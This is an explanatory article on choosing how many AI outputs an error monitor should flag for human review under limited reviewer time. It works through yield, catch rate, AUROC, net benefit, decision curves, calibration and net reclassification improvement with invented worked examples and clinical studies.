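# How many AI outputs should an error monitor flag when human reviewers have limited time?

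## What an AI error monitor does and how its flags use up review time

An AI error monitor scores each output of another AI system on how likely that output is to be wrong. When the score is high enough, the monitor raises a flag, which is a request for a person to check the output. The output might be a reading of a brain scan, a summary of a patient's record or an answer about a company's accounts.

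Error monitors exist because people cannot check every output. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studied AI-written summaries of patient records. Clinicians took about ten minutes to grade each summary on a nine-part scale, while a language model took 22 seconds and cost about five US cents. A hospital can therefore have a model score every summary while its clinicians read only a few. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a 2026 policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that most deployed clinical AI systems lack robust performance monitoring.

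Designers build error monitors in three main ways. In the first, a second model does the same task independently, and its disagreement counts as a warning. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five models to look for bleeding on head CT scans and scored each of a commercial detector's readings by how many of the five agreed with it. The second uses the AI's own confidence as the score. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured confidence from the probabilities of the words in an answer, from the model's true-or-false verdict on that answer, and from the agreement among eight repeat answers to the same question. In the third, a language model grades each output, as in the work of Croxford and colleagues. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (2026) proposes using such a judge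 to pick out the uncertain or safety-sensitive answers to patients' questions that a clinician should see.

### From score to flag

Someone has to choose a cut-off, the score level at which an output is flagged, and the cut-off can differ depending on what the AI reported. When the commercial detector reported a bleed, Fang and colleagues called for a closer look if two or fewer of their five models agreed with it. When it reported no bleed, they called for one only if none of the five agreed. They warn that a carelessly chosen cut-off wastes radiologists' time on scans the detector read correctly, especially where bleeds are rare.

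The cut-off determines the flag rate, which is the share of all outputs that the monitor flags. The flag budget is the largest number of flags that managers ask reviewers to handle in a given period. Review capacity is the number of outputs that reviewers can check properly in that period. At ten minutes a check, one reviewer working eight hours has a capacity of 48 outputs. A manager can still set a budget of 100 flags for that reviewer, who must then hurry or leave some unopened.

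An organisation can fix either the review budget or the score cut-off. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, analyse a fixed budget, where the monitor flags the most suspicious answers until the budget is used up. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score leaves the flags unchanged. With a fixed cut-off, the actual size of the scores matters, and the number of flags varies with the day's outputs.

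### The four outcomes of flagging

In an invented example, an AI system produces 1,000 outputs a day and 50 of them are wrong, so the base error rate (the share of all outputs that are wrong before any review) is 5%. The monitor flags the 100 outputs with the highest scores, and 32 of those are wrong.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output wrong | 32 (caught errors) | 18 (missed errors) | 50 |
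| Output right | 68 (false flags) | 882 (rightly left alone) | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The catch rate, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of wrong outputs that the monitor flags, here 32 of 50, or 64%. The yield, which they call positive predictive value, is the share of flags that point to a real error, here 32 of 100, or 32%. A false flag is a flag on a correct output. False flags are easy to misreport because the same 68 can correctly be reported as 68% of flags or 7% of correct outputs (68 of 950).

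The table also shows the risk of relying on an unflagged output. Of the 900 unflagged outputs, 18 contain errors, or 2%, compared with 5% of all outputs. Gulati and Wunder prove that, in general, the error rate among unflagged outputs equals the base error rate times (1 − catch rate) / (1 − flag rate). If the flag rate and base error rate are known, the catch rate and the error rate among unflagged outputs can therefore be calculated from each other, so a developer who reports both provides no more evidence than one who reports either.

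With a fixed cut-off, a rise in AI errors can produce more flags than reviewers have time to check. If the AI in the same example makes 100 errors instead of 50, and the monitor still flags 64% of wrong outputs and 7% of right ones, it raises about 128 flags. A team that can review 100 has to leave 28 unreviewed.

The correction rate is the share of correctly flagged errors that the reviewer recognises and fixes, and it can differ between two monitors with equal catch rates. A queue full of real errors can therefore be a poor use of reviewers' time. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two queues drawn from a constructed set of 720 answers, half of them wrong, with room to review 144. One queue ranked the answers by suspicion alone. The other also weighed how serious each likely type of error was and how easily a reviewer could repair it. Almost all the answers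 in both queues were wrong, but the available evidence was enough to repair about 43 errors in the first and about 102 in the second. No human reviewers took part; fixed rules decided which errors were repairable.

### Why yield is low when errors are rare

Yield depends on the AI system as much as on the monitor. Write *c* for the catch rate, *b* for the base error rate and *f* for the share of right outputs that the monitor flags. Then

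$$\text{yield} = \frac{c\,b}{c\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

In the example, *c* is 0.64, *b* is 0.05 and *f* is about 0.07, which gives the yield of 32%. If the same monitor were used on a worse AI system that gets 20% of its outputs wrong, the yield would rise to 69%. On a better system that gets 1% wrong, it would fall to 8%. As the AI improves, the monitor has more correct outputs to flag by mistake, so it looks worse to reviewers even though it hasn't changed.

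Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, illustrate the effect with an 18-year-old blood donor whose HIV test came back positive. The test detected almost every infection and cleared 99.5% of uninfected people. But about 2 in 10,000 female college students of her age carried the virus at the time, so her chance of infection was only around 4%. Small differences in *f* also change the yield a lot when the base rate is low. For an event that affects 2% of patients a day, a test with a 99% catch rate has a yield of about 66% if it flags 1% of the unaffected patients, and about 33% if it flags 4% of them.

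### What each added batch of flags finds

A monitor that ranks outputs reasonably well puts the likeliest errors first, so each increase in the flag budget adds outputs that are less likely to be wrong. The table below shows how the monitor in the running example performs at five flag budgets. The last column assumes each check takes ten minutes.

| Flags a day | Errors caught | Catch rate | Yield of all flags | Errors in the added batch | Yield of the added batch | Checking time per added error |
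|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 24% | 60% | 12 in 20 | 60% | 17 min |
| 50 | 22 | 44% | 44% | 10 in 30 | 33% | 30 min |
| 100 | 32 | 64% | 32% | 10 in 50 | 20% | 50 min |
| 200 | 40 | 80% | 20% | 8 in 100 | 8% | 2 h 5 min |
| 400 | 46 | 92% | 11.5% | 6 in 200 | 3% | 5 h 33 min |

The yield of all flags is the figure that a dashboard would normally show, and it flatters the larger budgets. At 400 flags it stands at 11.5%, or about one error in nine checks. The last 200 of those flags found six errors between them, at a cost of 33 hours. A reviewer who pulled outputs at random from the whole day's work would have a yield of 5%, which is better than 3%. (The monitor is still doing something down there: the 800 outputs below the 200 mark held ten errors, so a random pick from those would have a yield of only 1.25%.)

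Whether finding six more errors is worth 33 hours depends on how serious a missed error is, which a measure called net benefit takes into account. The table assumes that people check the 400th flag as carefully as the 20th. It therefore leaves out alert fatigue, the drop in response that many clinicians blame on too many alerts or too many useless ones.

The invented figures are reasonably fair to monitors. Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025), in *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, tested several ways of finding wrong steps in a language model's solutions to school mathematics problems. To catch 90% of the wrong steps, their best method had to flag 31% of the right ones. On the example's 1,000 outputs, those rates would mean about 343 flags to catch 45 errors, a yield of 13%. That result is close to the bottom rows of the table, though the comparison is rough because about half the steps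 in the test were wrong.

A low catch rate can reflect a small flag budget rather than a poor monitor. With 20 flags and 50 errors, even a perfect monitor catches only 40% of the errors. Gulati and Wunder report a catch rate of 10% for one monitor at a 5% flag rate. The language model under review, Llama 3.1 8B, got half its answers wrong on that test, so flagging 5% of the answers could catch at most about 10% of the errors. Nearly every flag had therefore found an error.

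### Flags per output, per patient and per reviewer-hour

A flag rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as one output. Mavi and colleagues tested a language model on conversations that averaged 13.5 questions each. It answered 81.2% of the questions correctly but completed only 16.1% of the conversations without a mistake. The base error rate is therefore 19% if the unit is an answer and 84% if it is a conversation. If a monitor correctly identified wrong answers and flagged every conversation that contained one, it would send most conversations to a reviewer.

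Counting flagged patients also hides some of the review work, because each admission counts once however many alerts it sets off. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* (Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues, 2026) compared a new warning model with an older rule-based tool in a children's intensive care unit, with both set to catch 38% of emergencies. Counted by admission, the old tool flagged 9.4 patients for each one who had an emergency, about 1.6 times the new model's 6.0. But the old tool raised 0.10 alerts per patient per day, more than three times the new model's 0.03.

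Staffing needs depend on the number of flags per reviewer-hour. Mehta and colleagues give a similar measure. They estimate that their model, set to catch 80% of emergencies and prevented from repeating an alert on the same patient within 12 hours, would raise about ten alerts per 12-hour shift in a 100-bed unit. In the running example, two reviewers working eight-hour days share 100 flags, or 6.25 flags per reviewer-hour. At ten minutes a check, each reviewer can handle six an hour, so 100 flags is slightly more than they can check.

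### Why one summary score does not settle the flag rate

Developers usually summarise a monitor with the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the catch rate against the share of correct outputs flagged as the cut-off moves from strict to lax. The area is the chance that the monitor scores a randomly chosen wrong output as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

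AUROC reflects performance across all flag rates. Gulati and Wunder prove that the catch rate, averaged over every flag rate from 0 to 100%, equals *b*/2 + (1 − *b*) × AUROC. A flag rate of 80% therefore counts as much as one of 5%, though few organisations would pay people to check 80% of AI outputs. Joining the points of the running example with straight lines gives an average catch rate of 0.86 and an AUROC of about 0.88. Two-thirds of that average catch rate comes from flag rates above 40%, and less than a twentieth comes from flag rates of 10% or below, where a team with limited time would work.

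Two monitors can therefore have similar AUROCs but catch different shares of the errors when reviewers can check only a few outputs. On 1,319 school mathematics problems answered by the language model Qwen2.5 7B, Gulati and Wunder compared the model's own yes-or-no verdict on each answer with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. The verdict had an AUROC of 0.873 and the probe 0.858, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With 5% of the answers flagged for review, the probe caught 40% of the errors and the verdict caught 31%. With 20% flagged, the probe no longer had an advantage.

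A monitor with a higher AUROC can even create more review work. Romero-Brufau and colleagues compare two sample warning scores for hospital wards, with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.88. At the cut-offs they examine, the first catches 85% of deteriorating patients with 16 alerts a day per 100 patients, and the second catches 70% with six. About two patients in 100 deteriorate on a given day, so the ten additional daily alerts find roughly one more such patient every three days. Some hospitals would accept the extra alerts for that gain and others would not, and the AUROC doesn't help them decide.

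Anyone who runs a monitor has to decide how many flags to raise, based on how long each check takes and how well reviewers cope with the load. They also have to find out how much the monitor improves on their existing way of choosing what to review, which depends heavily on what they already use. Wang tested a probe on a language model's answers to questions about company filings, assuming reviewers could check a fifth of them. Random checks would catch 20% of the errors, and the probe caught 45%. A combination of the model's own confidence signals, most of which the model produces anyway while writing the answer, caught 38%. A firm that already sorts its answers by those signals would therefore catch seven percentage points more of the errors by using the probe.

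## Decision theory: when a flag is worth a reviewer's time

Every check takes a reviewer's time, but only a check that finds an error is worth that time. Whether to flag an output therefore depends on how likely it is to be wrong, and on how the benefit of catching an error compares with the time wasted on a needless check. In *Decision curve analysis revisited*, Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) give a short derivation for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease, and it applies equally well to reviewers.

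Let *q* be the chance that an output is wrong. Let *V* be the net gain from checking a wrong output, meaning the value of catching the error minus the cost of the check, and let *C* be the cost of checking a right one. A check is worth making if

$$qV > (1-q)C$$

The two sides are equal when *q* reaches the threshold probability, *p*:

$$p = \frac{C}{C+V}$$

In the running example a check takes ten minutes, so *C* is ten minutes. Suppose the organisation would spend up to 100 minutes of reviewer time to catch one error. Subtracting the ten-minute check leaves a *V* of 90 minutes, so *p* is 10/(10 + 90), or 10%. When a check takes equally long whether or not it finds an error, *p* is the time per check divided by the most time the organisation would spend to catch one error.

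Missed errors seem to be absent from this formula, but *V* includes them. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, start by giving each of the four outcomes its own value, *U*, and look for the chance of error at which acting and not acting come out equal:

$$p\,U_{\text{caught}} + (1-p)\,U_{\text{false flag}} = p\,U_{\text{missed}} + (1-p)\,U_{\text{left alone}}$$

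Rearranging gives the same threshold, where *V* is the value of catching an error minus the value of missing it, and *C* is the value of leaving a correct output alone minus the value of checking it.

### Net benefit and the best flag budget

Net benefit applies this trade-off to a whole set of outputs. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), where they compared models that predicted whether prostate cancer had spread to the seminal vesicles. They wanted a measure that needed only the test data, without the separate estimates of costs and benefits that a full decision analysis requires. Their formula is

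$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where *TP* is the number of caught errors, *FP* the number of false flags and *n* the number of outputs. The weight *p*/(1 − *p*) equals *C*/*V*, the cost of a needless check as a fraction of the gain from a caught error. Rousson and Zumbrunn trace the underlying sum, profit from hits minus loss from false alarms, to the philosopher C. S. Peirce. Vickers and Elkin divided it by the profit per hit, so a user has to supply only the ratio.

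At a threshold of 10%, each false flag offsets one-ninth of the benefit of catching an error. In the running example, 32 of the monitor's 100 flags catch errors and 68 are false, so its net benefit is 32 − 68/9, or 24.4 per 1,000 outputs. This is equivalent to catching 24.4 errors with no false flags. The table gives the net benefit for each flag budget at four values of *p*.

| Flags a day | Yield of the added batch | Net benefit per 1,000 outputs, *p* = 2% | *p* = 5% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 20% |
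|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (check nothing) | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 60% | 11.8 | 11.6 | 11.1 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 33% | 21.4 | 20.5 | 18.9 | 15.0 |
| 100 | 20% | 30.6 | 28.4 | 24.4 | 15.0 |
| 200 | 8% | 36.7 | 31.6 | 22.2 | 0 |
| 400 | 3% | 38.8 | 27.4 | 6.7 | −42.5 |
| 1,000 (check everything) | 0.7% | 30.6 | 0 | −55.6 | −187.5 |

At *p* = 10%, the best of these budgets is 100 flags. Net benefit rises as long as the next flags are likely enough to find errors. If a team adds *m* flags and *e* of them find errors, net benefit per *n* outputs changes by

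$$e - (m-e)\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is positive exactly when *e*/*m* is greater than *p*. The best flag rate is therefore the point where the yield of the next flags falls below the threshold probability. Going from 50 flags to 100 adds a batch with a yield of 20%, which is worth having at a threshold of 10%. Going from 100 to 200 adds a batch with a yield of 8%, which isn't. (Yield also falls within each batch, so the exact optimum could be somewhat above or below 100.)

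Counting reviewer minutes gives the same answer. The organisation is willing to spend up to 100 minutes to catch an error, but raising the budget from 100 to 200 flags takes 125 minutes for each additional error caught. Raising it from 200 to 400 lowers net benefit by a further 15.6.

### Reading a decision curve

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability, *p*. In the table, each row gives the values for a monitor with a fixed budget. The curve for a monitor that flags every output with at least a chance *p* of being wrong takes its values from different rows, because the number of flags falls from 400 at a threshold of 2% to 200 at 5% and 100 at 10%. Analysts normally draw two more lines, one for checking nothing and one for checking everything. The first stays at zero. The second starts at the base error rate, here 5%, when *p* is zero, and falls as *p* rises,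 crossing zero where *p* equals the base error rate. A monitor is worth using at a given threshold only if its curve is above both lines there.

Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, explains these comparisons in terms of yield. If *s* is the flag rate and *u* is the error rate among unflagged outputs, then

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{s}{1-p}(\text{yield} - p) = \text{net benefit of checking everything} + \frac{1-s}{1-p}(p-u)$$

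A monitor thus beats checking nothing exactly when its yield is above *p*, and beats checking everything exactly when the error rate among unflagged outputs is below *p*. This explains the ties in the table. With 200 flags, the yield is 20%, so the monitor ties with checking nothing at a threshold of 20%. With 100 flags, 2% of the unflagged outputs are wrong, so the monitor ties with checking everything at a threshold of 2%.

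A monitor can meet both of Hoessly's conditions and still run at a poor flag rate, because the conditions concern the average flag, while the best rate depends on whether one more flag would add net benefit. At a threshold of 10%, for example, flagging 400 outputs a day meets both conditions, since the yield is 11.5% and fewer than 1% of the unflagged outputs are wrong. But it delivers only about a quarter of the net benefit of flagging 100.

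*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) gives an example of a test that looks reasonable but fails. Of 100 hypothetical men with raised levels of a protein linked to prostate cancer, 25 have a high-grade tumour. A new blood marker is positive in 72 of the men, including 22 of the 25 with tumours. Compared with a biopsy for everyone, using the marker spares 25 men an unnecessary procedure but misses three cancers. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 16.4 per 100 men, against 16.7 for a biopsy for everyone, so the urologist should ignore the marker. It fails Hoessly's condition because three of the 28 men with a negative result have cancer, which is 10.7% and just above the threshold.

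Some teams already check every output and want a monitor so that they can check fewer. For them, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, recommend expressing net benefit as the number of needless checks avoided. In the running example, 100 flags leave 882 correct outputs unchecked and miss 18 errors. At a threshold of 10%, each missed error cancels the benefit of nine avoided checks, so the net benefit is the same as avoiding 720 needless checks (882 − 9 × 18) and missing no errors.

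The analyst can subtract the monitor's running cost from the net benefit. Suppose the monitor costs five US cents per output, as in the study by Croxford and colleagues, and a reviewer's hour costs $60. Scoring 1,000 outputs then costs $50. The 90 minutes gained from a caught error are worth $90, so the running cost equals 0.6 of a caught error, and net benefit at 100 flags falls from 24.4 to 23.9. The 2016 paper by Vickers and colleagues uses the same method for tests that are themselves a burden. If doctors would do at most 30 MRI scans to find one high-grade cancer, even if the scan were perfect, the analyst subtracts 1/30 from the net benefit of any model that needs a scan.

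### What miscalibration does

A monitor is calibrated if its stated chances of error match what reviewers find, so that about one in ten of the outputs it scores at 10% is wrong. Flagging every output that scores at least *p* works only if the monitor is calibrated. In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every risk from a cancer model by ten. The patients' ranking stays the same, so the AUROC doesn't change. But a doctor would tell a man with a 40% risk that it was 4%, and the man would go without a biopsy.

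In the running example, net benefit falls whether the monitor's scores are too high or too low. Suppose the threshold is 10%. If the monitor scores outputs at 12% when their true chance of error is 3%, it raises 400 flags instead of 100, and net benefit falls from 24.4 to 6.7. If it scores outputs at 8% when their true chance is 33%, it flags only the top 20, and net benefit falls to 11.1.

Worse errors in the scores can make a monitor harmful, meaning that a team would do better without it. As Hoessly explains, when the scores overstate the chance of error, the queue fills with correct outputs until the yield drops below *p*. This happens mainly when *p* is above the base error rate. At a threshold of 20%, a monitor that raises 400 flags has a net benefit of −42.5, so reviewers should switch it off. When the scores understate the chance of error, too many errors remain in the unflagged outputs,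 mainly when *p* is below the base error rate. At a threshold of 2%, a monitor that flags only 50 outputs leaves errors in 2.9% of the rest, and its net benefit is 21.4, well short of the 30.6 from checking everything. Vickers and colleagues cite a real case, a prostate cancer model that underestimated risk and so did worse than giving every man at raised risk a biopsy.

Miscalibration doesn't always do that much damage. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women. ADNEX underestimated risk overall, and 23% more tumours were malignant than it predicted. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit was still 0.44 per woman, compared with 0.43 for treating every tumour as malignant.

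Developers can often repair calibration without building a new monitor by using past reviews to fit a rule that converts each score into the observed error rate. Millard and colleagues propose drawing a second curve that shows the net benefit a model would have if its scores were perfectly calibrated. The gap between the two curves shows how much recalibration could gain. In their simulated data, the gap was large for thresholds between 0.1 and 0.6. A fixed flag budget avoids the calibration problem, but someone still has to choose the budget based on the yields reviewers observe.

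### Choosing the threshold probability

Few people can state their threshold probability when asked directly. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking doctors the most patients they would send for biopsy to find one cancer. An answer of 10 means a threshold of 10%, and an answer of 20 means 5%. Their 2019 guide describes another method, in which the doctor starts with risks that make the decision obvious, such as 2% and 98%, and then considers less extreme ones until no longer sure.

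A single threshold is seldom enough, because people reasonably disagree. In the 2016 paper, an imagined urologist explains how he would set a range. He would do a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer, though some of his colleagues would act at 6% or 7%. He rules out anything below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection and the risk of cancer should be higher than that. His upper limit is 20%, because he can't imagine many patients refusing a biopsy at a higher risk. For ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians from several countries produced a wider range, from 5% to 40%.

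An AI error monitor requires a similar conversation, but with more people, because no one group has all the knowledge. Reviewers know how long it takes to check an output and correct an error. Managers are more likely to know how much a missed error harms the organisation. Asking "How many outputs would you check to find one error like this?" lets both groups answer in the same unit. If their answers range from five to 20 checks, *p* lies between 20% and 5%. Across that range, the monitor in the running example is better than checking nothing or checking everything, as long as its budget suits the threshold. But the best budget falls from 200 flags at 5% to 50 or 100 at 20%, so the two groups could agree to install the monitor and still need to settle how many outputs it should flag.

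*A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* (2026) describes a model that selects breast cell samples for an expert to re-examine or for a confirmatory tissue test, a decision similar to a reviewer's. The researchers chose a range of thresholds from 5% to 30% in advance. They explained that a missed cancer counts 19 times as much as an unnecessary referral at 5%, and about 2.3 times as much at 30%. The model did better than referring all samples or none over most of that range.

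For a calibrated monitor, net benefit never rises as the threshold *p* increases, because each false flag counts for more. In the running example, the best achievable net benefit falls from 38.8 at 2% to 24.4 at 10% and 15.0 at 20%. Garcia-Lopez, Jiménez-Gómez and colleagues (2025) write in *Survival analysis using machine learning in transplantation* that the threshold where net benefit peaks can be considered optimal. For a calibrated monitor, that rule would select the lowest threshold on the chart, as if reviewers' time were almost unlimited.

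*Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy* (2025) makes a related mistake. It treats the range between the points where the model's curve crosses the two default lines as the reasonable range of thresholds. In the running example, that would be 0.7% to 60%. This range contains every threshold at which the monitor beats both defaults, including many that no manager would hold, so a test over it can't show the monitor doing worse than a default. Vickers and colleagues call this kind of reasoning a frequent and fundamental misunderstanding. The threshold depends on the harm errors do and the time checks take, and the curve shows only how well the monitor does at a threshold someone has already chosen.

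### Cost curves and other measures

Computer scientists developed cost curves for the same problem. They plot the expected cost of a model's mistakes, so lower is better. Millard and colleagues compared decision curves with one type, the Brier curve, which also flags a case when its predicted chance is at least *p*. If *b* is the base error rate and *B* is the loss on the Brier curve, then

$$\text{net benefit} = b - \frac{B}{2(1-p)}$$

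At a given threshold, *b* and *p* are the same for every monitor, so the monitor with the lowest loss also has the highest net benefit. In the running example, 18 missed errors and 68 false flags at a threshold of 10% give a loss of 0.046 per output, which converts to a net benefit of 24.4 per 1,000 outputs.

The two methods can give conflicting results when someone averages performance over several thresholds. A decision curve keeps the value of a caught error fixed, so a higher *p* means only that a needless check is a greater loss. A Brier curve keeps the sum of the losses from a needless check and a missed error fixed, so a higher *p* also means that a missed error is a smaller loss. Millard and colleagues conclude that neither assumption holds in general and that anyone who needs a combined score should work out the actual losses. Comparing monitors at one threshold at a time avoids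 this problem.

Another form of cost analysis searches the data for the cut-off with the lowest expected cost. When Van Calster and colleagues applied it to ADNEX, counting a missed cancer as nine times worse than a false alarm, the best cut-off was a predicted risk of 6%. That weighting implies a threshold of 10% if the predicted risks are accurate, but a lower cut-off makes sense for a model that understates risk.

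Van Calster and colleagues also judged 32 performance measures for models of this kind. They asked whether each measure is proper, meaning that on average no model can beat one that gives the true probabilities, and whether it keeps statistical accuracy separate from practical value or else weighs the costs of mistakes correctly. Seventeen measures passed on both counts. The authors recommend reporting four things:

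- the AUROC
- a calibration plot
- net benefit with a decision curve, or a similar measure of practical value
- a plot of the predicted chances for cases and non-cases

*The Lancet Digital Health* published a version of the guidance as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025).

Several popular measures failed, and in the running example they lead to different flag budgets. Accuracy, the share of outputs that the monitor sorts correctly, is highest at 20 flags a day. The F1 score, which combines yield and catch rate, is highest at 50. The Youden index, the catch rate minus the share of right outputs flagged, is highest at 200. Choosing a budget by any of these measures doesn't require anyone to state how much harm an error does. Using the Youden index amounts to setting *p* equal to the base error rate, which would make the right threshold depend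 on how often the AI is wrong instead of on the consequences of its errors. F1 was the only measure to fail on both counts. The guidance also rejects net reclassification improvement, a score for comparing a new model with an old one, as improper.

Statisticians disagree about how to treat uncertainty in net benefit. Hoessly recommends showing it, for instance with confidence bands. Vickers and colleagues argue in their 2019 guide that people who have to choose should take the option with the highest expected value, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. They accept that confidence intervals help in deciding whether to collect more data. That decision comes up often with error monitors, because a small test contains few errors. Van Calster and colleagues mention early advice to have at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. At a base error rate of 5%, getting that many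 errors takes 2,000 to 4,000 outputs that someone has already checked.

### Unequal errors, uncorrected errors and scarce time

Net benefit at a single threshold treats every caught error as equally valuable. An AI system that summarises patient records can misspell a street name or give the wrong dose of a drug, and no single threshold suits both errors. Averaging over a range of thresholds doesn't solve this. *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two equally large groups of patients. In one group, neither a diagnosis nor a false alarm matters much, and the threshold is 10%. In the other, both are matters of life and death, and the threshold is 11%. An average that weights the two thresholds equally counts the trivial decisions as much as the vital ones.

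One answer is to give each kind of error its own value. Suppose a check takes ten minutes, catching a wrong dose is worth 500 minutes, and catching a minor slip is worth 50. A check is then worthwhile if the chance of a wrong dose is at least 2% or the chance of a minor slip is at least 20%. If an output could contain either error, the reviewer adds the expected gains. A 1% chance of a wrong dose is worth five minutes and a 12% chance of a minor slip is worth six, so the output deserves a ten-minute check even though neither risk reaches its own threshold. To judge a monitor across several kinds of decision, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues weight each net benefit by the value of a true positive. If a lifestyle programme prevents half as many heart attacks as statins, its net benefit counts half as much.

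Vickers and Elkin's method needs only a ratio, but combining different kinds of error requires knowing how much each matters relative to the others. The monitor must also estimate what kind of error an output may contain, as well as the chance that it is wrong. Where it can't estimate the kind of error, the organisation could group outputs by what is at stake, for instance by separating prescriptions from appointment letters, and set a threshold for each group.

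Net benefit also counts a flagged error as a gain even if nobody corrects it. Vickers and colleagues (2016) acknowledge that the method assumes doctors and patients act on the result in line with their stated preferences. They note that an anxious doctor might recommend a biopsy even when the risk is low, and suggest adding studies of what people actually do with a model.

Including the correction rate in the threshold solves part of the problem. The 2019 guide does this for drugs. If a heart drug causes serious side effects in 1% of patients, and these are as bad as a heart attack, a drug that prevents a tenth of heart attacks is worth giving only to patients whose risk is at least 10%. If it prevents a fifth, the threshold is 5%. In the running example, suppose reviewers recognise and fix only 40% of the errors that the monitor flags. A flag on a real error is then worth 40 minutes on average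 instead of 100, the threshold rises from 10% to 25%, and the best budget in the table falls from 100 flags to 50. If reviewers also sometimes "correct" an output that was right, *C* rises, and so does the threshold. The adjustment works only if the correction rate stays the same as the number of flags grows. If the rate falls, each added flag also makes the earlier ones less valuable, so comparing the next batch's yield with a fixed *p* will lead to too many flags.

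Finally, the formula accounts for the value of reviewers' time but doesn't limit how much of it is used. At a threshold of 10%, the running example calls for 100 flags, which take 16 hours and 40 minutes to check. An organisation with one reviewer has only eight hours, enough for 48 checks. One reply is that *C* should include the value of whatever the reviewer would otherwise have done with the time, so that a shortage of reviewers raises the threshold. In this example, the useful checks left undone have yields of 20% or more, so a threshold of 10% understates what the reviewer's time is worth. The true value of that time is hard to know in advance and can change with the day's queue, so some models fix the number of review hours instead.

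## Statistics of added value: net reclassification improvement and its critics

A monitor can have a positive net benefit and still not be worth using, because reviewers might find as many errors in the same hours by another method. With 50 flags a day, the monitor in the running example catches 22 of the 50 errors. Reviewers who checked 50 outputs at random would catch two or three. Suppose checking the 50 longest outputs would catch eight, and checking the 50 with the AI's lowest confidence scores would catch 15. A team that now checks at random would catch about 20 more errors a day with the monitor, while a team that already sorts by confidence would catch seven more. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* makes the same point about medicine, where a test's added value depends on what doctors already know and on whether the result changes their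 decisions.

The comparison is fair only if both methods get the same number of checks. If a vendor compared 100 flags from the monitor with 50 based on the AI's confidence, the monitor would catch 17 more errors (32 against 15). Ten of those would come from the 50 extra checks, and only seven from better choices of what to check.

A team can also combine the monitor's score with the AI's confidence. The fair test is then to compare the combination with confidence alone. Medical statisticians have long studied this kind of comparison, between an old model that uses the established predictors and a new model that adds one more.

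### How NRI is calculated

Researchers usually compared an old model with a new one by subtracting their AUROCs. Heart researchers found this discouraging, because promising blood tests and scans hardly changed the AUROC of models that already included age, smoking and blood pressure. In 2008 the statistician Michael Pencina and colleagues proposed net reclassification improvement (NRI) as an alternative. Kerr, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Net Reclassification Indices for Evaluating Risk Prediction Instruments*, put the number of papers using it within five years at about 800.

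NRI sorts cases into risk categories under each model and counts the moves between categories. For an error monitor, an "event" is a wrong output and a "non-event" is a right one. An output moves up if the new method puts it in a higher category than the old one did, and down if the new method puts it in a lower one. Then

$$\text{NRI} = \underbrace{P(\text{up}\mid\text{wrong}) - P(\text{down}\mid\text{wrong})}_{\text{event part}} + \underbrace{P(\text{down}\mid\text{right}) - P(\text{up}\mid\text{right})}_{\text{non-event part}}$$

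With only two categories, flagged and not flagged, an output moves up if only the monitor flags it and down if only the old method does. In the running example, suppose the old method is the AI's own confidence, each method flags 50 outputs, and 21 of those outputs are the same.

| | Both flag it | Only the monitor flags it (up) | Only confidence flags it (down) | Neither flags it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
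| Output wrong | 11 | 11 | 4 | 24 | 50 |
| Output right | 10 | 18 | 25 | 897 | 950 |
| Total | 21 | 29 | 29 | 921 | 1,000 |

The event part is (11 − 4)/50, or 0.14. The non-event part is (25 − 18)/950, or 0.007. The NRI is their sum, 0.147.

Of 1,000 outputs, the monitor moves 36 in the right direction and 22 in the wrong one, a net improvement of 14 outputs, or 1.4%. The NRI is 0.147 because it adds shares of two groups of very different sizes. This sum has a maximum of 2 and isn't a share of all outputs. Kerr and colleagues list reading it as one, which here would mean that the monitor sorts 14.7% of outputs better, among the common mistakes.

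Three years later Pencina and colleagues added a category-free version for cases where nobody has agreed on a cut-off. It counts any change in the predicted chance of error, however small:

$$\text{NRI}_{>0} = P(\hat p_{\text{new}} > \hat p_{\text{old}}\mid\text{wrong}) - P(\hat p_{\text{new}} < \hat p_{\text{old}}\mid\text{wrong}) + P(\hat p_{\text{new}} < \hat p_{\text{old}}\mid\text{right}) - P(\hat p_{\text{new}} > \hat p_{\text{old}}\mid\text{right})$$

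### When both methods raise the same number of flags

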